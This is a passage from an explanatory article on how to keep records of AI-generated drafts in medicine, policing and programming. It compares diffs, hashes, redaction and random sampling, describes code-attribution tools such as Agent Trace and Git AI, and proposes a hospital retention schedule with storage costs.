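| Edit statistics, such as the percentage of words changed | Only roughly | Shows how much someone changed | Can help choose between models |
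| A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the draft | No | Can prove that a surviving copy is genuine | No |
| A redacted draft, without private details | Mostly | Often | Mostly |
| A random sample of full drafts | Yes | Rarely | Yes, with fewer examples |

For the Keppra note, a reverse diff would replace words 3 and 4 ("500 mg") with "one pump" and delete words 7 and 8 ("refractory focal"). Applying the diff rebuilds the draft exactly, so storing it doesn't improve privacy.

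A reverse diff saves space, which was already cheap, but unlike a stored draft, it can fail if the signed note changes. Suppose somebody later amends the note to begin "Continue oral Keppra 500 mg". The diff replaces words 3 and 4, which are now "Keppra 500", with "one pump", so the rebuilt draft begins "Continue oral one pump mg". The software must therefore keep the exact version of the note that it originally compared with the draft.

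Edit statistics, such as the 29% for the Keppra note, don't show what changed. A program could keep some of that information by sorting each edit into a category, such as "medication dose corrected", before deleting the draft, much as Axon's software summarises officers' edits. The categories would help an auditor, but without the draft, no one could check whether the program had sorted an edit correctly or later count a kind of error that the categories didn't cover.

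A hash is a code computed from the draft, and it contains no readable text. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 32-byte code whatever the length of the draft, and changing one letter produces a completely different code. As far as anyone knows, it is impractical to construct a second text with the same code.

Suppose the police keep only the hash of the draft in the Ortiz case, but the officer once emailed the draft to a colleague. Reid's lawyer can have an expert compute the hash of the emailed copy. If the hashes match, the copy is identical to the draft and shows whether the draft had "at" or "to". Without a copy, the hash mainly shows whether the officer changed anything, since an unedited report has the same hash as its draft.

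A hash can occasionally reveal more if the officer changed very little. The expert could take the signed report, replace "at" with "to" and see whether the hash matches. A program could try replacing each word of a 700-word report with each of 50,000 common words. An ordinary computer can finish these 35 million attempts in a few minutes. If the officer changed two words, there are about 600 trillion combinations to try.

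The same guessing could expose a private word that a doctor replaced in a medical note, so a plain hash is not always safe to share. A hospital can prevent such guessing by including a secret key in the hash calculation, but then anyone who wants to test a copy must ask whoever holds the key.

Hashes are more useful when kept with the drafts than in place of them. If the hospital stores the hashes where the archive's staff can't change them, it can later prove that nobody has altered the drafts. At AWS's rates, computing hashes for a million separately stored drafts costs about $1.27.

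Redaction keeps most of the text. In the Dublin example, the software could store "Stress due to [private detail about a relative]" instead of the sentence about the husband's visa, and leave "Intravenous drug use" for the auditor to find. Some tools already redact other kinds of secrets. Entire, whose software stores records of programmers' work with AI, scans them for passwords and similar secrets by looking for known patterns and measuring how random a string of characters looks. Patients' names and visa problems don't look random the way passwords often do, so a hospital would need a different detector and should expect it to miss some details.

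Redaction can also hide errors. The report that King County prosecutors cited named an officer who wasn't at the scene, and replacing every name with "[officer]" would hide that mistake. A consistent code for each person, such as "Officer 2", would keep it visible.

### What a random sample can measure

An auditor doesn't need every draft to measure an error rate. If 12% of the drafts in a random sample contain an error, the usual 95% margin of error is:

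margin = 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ number of drafts in the sample)

With 1,000 drafts, the margin is 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 10% and 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many drafts. The margin is almost the same whether the 1,000 come from a hundred thousand drafts or a hundred million.

For the catch rate, only the 120 or so faulty drafts count. If reviewers corrected 75% of those, the margin is about 8 points.

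Auditors usually have more drafts than they have time to check. Checking 1,000 drafts at ten minutes each takes 167 hours. A company that produces a million drafts a day and keeps 1% of them would store 10,000 a day, far more than it could review.

But a 1% sample will lack the draft behind a particular incident 99% of the time. Even if the same kind of mistake harms ten patients, the chance that the sample includes at least one of their drafts is only about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

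The hospital could keep more of the drafts that seem risky, such as every draft in which a doctor changed a dose, along with 1% of the rest. To estimate the overall error rate, auditors would have to count each draft from the 1% group as a hundred, or the rate would come out much too high. This method is of limited help in investigations, because a wrong dose is most dangerous when the doctor doesn't notice it, and the hospital would keep only 1% of the drafts with unnoticed wrong doses.

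The software should choose the random sample when it generates the drafts. If staff choose later, they can leave out the embarrassing ones.

### How programmers record what an AI wrote

Programmers have better records than people in most other professions, but those records usually leave out the AI's suggestion. Most programmers use a version control system called Git. Each time they save a set of changes as a commit, Git stores the files as they are at that moment, with the author's name, the time and a short message. It doesn't store what the files looked like between commits.

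Suppose an AI tool writes "if age > 18" for a website that admits adults. The programmer notices that this excludes 18-year-olds and corrects it to "if age >= 18" before committing. Git saves only the corrected line. Git's "blame" command shows who last changed a line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether the change came from a human, an AI or both.

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a standard format for this information. For each range of lines, a record can include the model's name and label the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. The corrected line would count as mixed. The format has no field for the original suggestion, so the record wouldn't show that the AI had written ">" and the programmer ">=". A record can link to the conversation that produced the code, where the suggestion may survive, but the link is optional, and the format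 doesn't specify where to store records.

Agent Trace also lets a record include a hash, so that software can recognise lines that have moved. Cursor's example uses MurmurHash, which is fast but not cryptographic. Someone could deliberately write different code with the same hash, so a matching hash would be poor evidence in a dispute.

Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, temporarily stores much more. After an AI agent edits a file, the tool saves the difference from the previous state as a checkpoint and marks it as the AI's work. It marks the programmer's edits as human. Until the programmer commits, these checkpoints would show ">" becoming ">=". Git AI then condenses them into a note that lists which AI session wrote which lines and links to the full session.

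Git AI also produces edit statistics. In an example from its instructions, the AI added 76 lines and the programmer accepted 47. The statistics don't show whether the other 29 were wrong or just unnecessary. Git AI can also log sessions that produced no code, which matters for measuring quality because a count based only on commits would leave out suggestions that programmers rejected entirely.

Recovering a suggestion usually requires the session log, which normally includes what the agent wrote to each file. In March, GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that every commit by the company's coding agent now links to the log of the session that produced it. The agent commits its work under its own name, so if a programmer corrects that work in a later commit, Git has both versions even without the log.

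Entire's *Checkpoints* describes a similar arrangement for agents from several companies. The software puts the log in a separate branch (a parallel history within the same project) and adds an identifier for the log to the commit message. When the hosting service GitLab combines several commits into one, its default settings drop the identifier, so the log still exists but nothing in the finished code points to it.

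In *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, Birkholz and Heldt (2026) want to combine the two kinds of record, what code an agent produced and how it produced it, in one format.

Full logs raise some of the same problems as stored medical drafts. Thoughtworks' *Entire CLI* (2026) suggests trying Entire's tool in collaborative teams "with a strong culture of trust", which is sensible because the logs also show how each programmer works. The logs can also be hard to delete, because programmers often copy a whole project, including its history, to their own computers. Entire can send the logs to a separate private project, and Git AI keeps them out of Git.

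### A retention schedule for one hospital

A hospital could copy this arrangement by putting only an identifier in the signed note and storing the draft in a separate archive. Suppose it produces 2,000 AI-drafted notes a day, or 730,000 a year. It wants to audit the scribe, investigate complaints and perhaps help train a better model. Its schedule might look like this, subject to the law where it operates:

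| Record | Who may read it | How long the hospital keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of each visit | Investigators with an open case | 30 days |
| Draft, transcript, prompt, model version, settings, times and a code for the editor | Investigators with an open case | 1 year |
| Audit sample of 1,000 visits a quarter, with audio, and with codes for names in the text | Auditors outside the doctors' line of management | Until the audit ends, and at most 6 months |
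| Training examples without names or unsuitable edits, where the hospital has permission for this use | The team that trains the model | Until they no longer improve the current model, and at most 1 year |
| Error counts by model version and department | Quality committee | 5 years |
| Hash of each draft, computed with a secret key | Records office | As long as the signed note |

Storage would cost about $21 a month, about $20 of it for audio. The software must pick the audit sample before day 30 so it can save those recordings for the auditors.

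Every night, the software deletes whatever has reached its deletion date and logs the identifiers, so that the hospital can show that a missing draft was deleted on schedule. If a patient withdraws permission for training, the hospital removes that patient's examples early. If a patient's erasure request succeeds, the hospital also removes the other records, unless it needs them for a legal claim.

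A complaint, a lawyer's letter or a serious injury triggers a legal hold. The legal office or the patient-safety office enters the note's identifier, and the software keeps every record linked to it. The hospital also tells the vendor to keep its copies. When the case closes, the legal office lifts the hold, and that night the software deletes any records whose retention period has ended.

An audit can also lead to action on a particular note. If an auditor finds a wrong dose that the doctor missed, whoever holds the key to the codes has to identify the patient quickly so that the doctor can correct the prescription.

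Suppose a doctor and patient agree on 1 March to stop tacrolimus, the signed note says to continue it, and the patient complains on 20 June. The hospital deleted the audio on 31 March, but the hold preserves the draft and the transcript. If the transcript has "stop" and the draft has "Continue", the language model probably made the mistake. If the transcript also has "continue", the hospital can't tell whether the speech recognition misheard the doctor or the doctor misspoke. Keeping all audio for a year would let the hospital check, but it would raise the storage bill to over $200 a month and leave the hospital with 730,000 recordings of private conversations.

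If the patient complains after 14 months, the draft is gone as well. The hospital can check what share of its past complaints arrived after more than a year. If it was 20%, a one-year limit would lose the draft in about one case in five. Keeping the text for a second year would add only about 60 cents a month in storage. The hospital therefore has to weigh those late complaints against the risk of holding another 730,000 drafts and transcripts that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

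The scribe's own settings may not fit the schedule. Athelas lets each site choose how many days to keep its scribe data, with a minimum of one, and deletes nothing if the site doesn't choose. But the same limit applies to audio and transcripts, so to delete audio after 30 days and transcripts after a year, the hospital would have to copy the transcripts into its own archive first.

Commure keeps audio, transcripts and generated notes for six years. When a user deletes a record, it disappears from the account, but authorised staff can still open it for legal and audit purposes. If the hospital used Commure's scribe and deleted its own copies of the drafts after a year, Commure would still have the generated notes for another five years.
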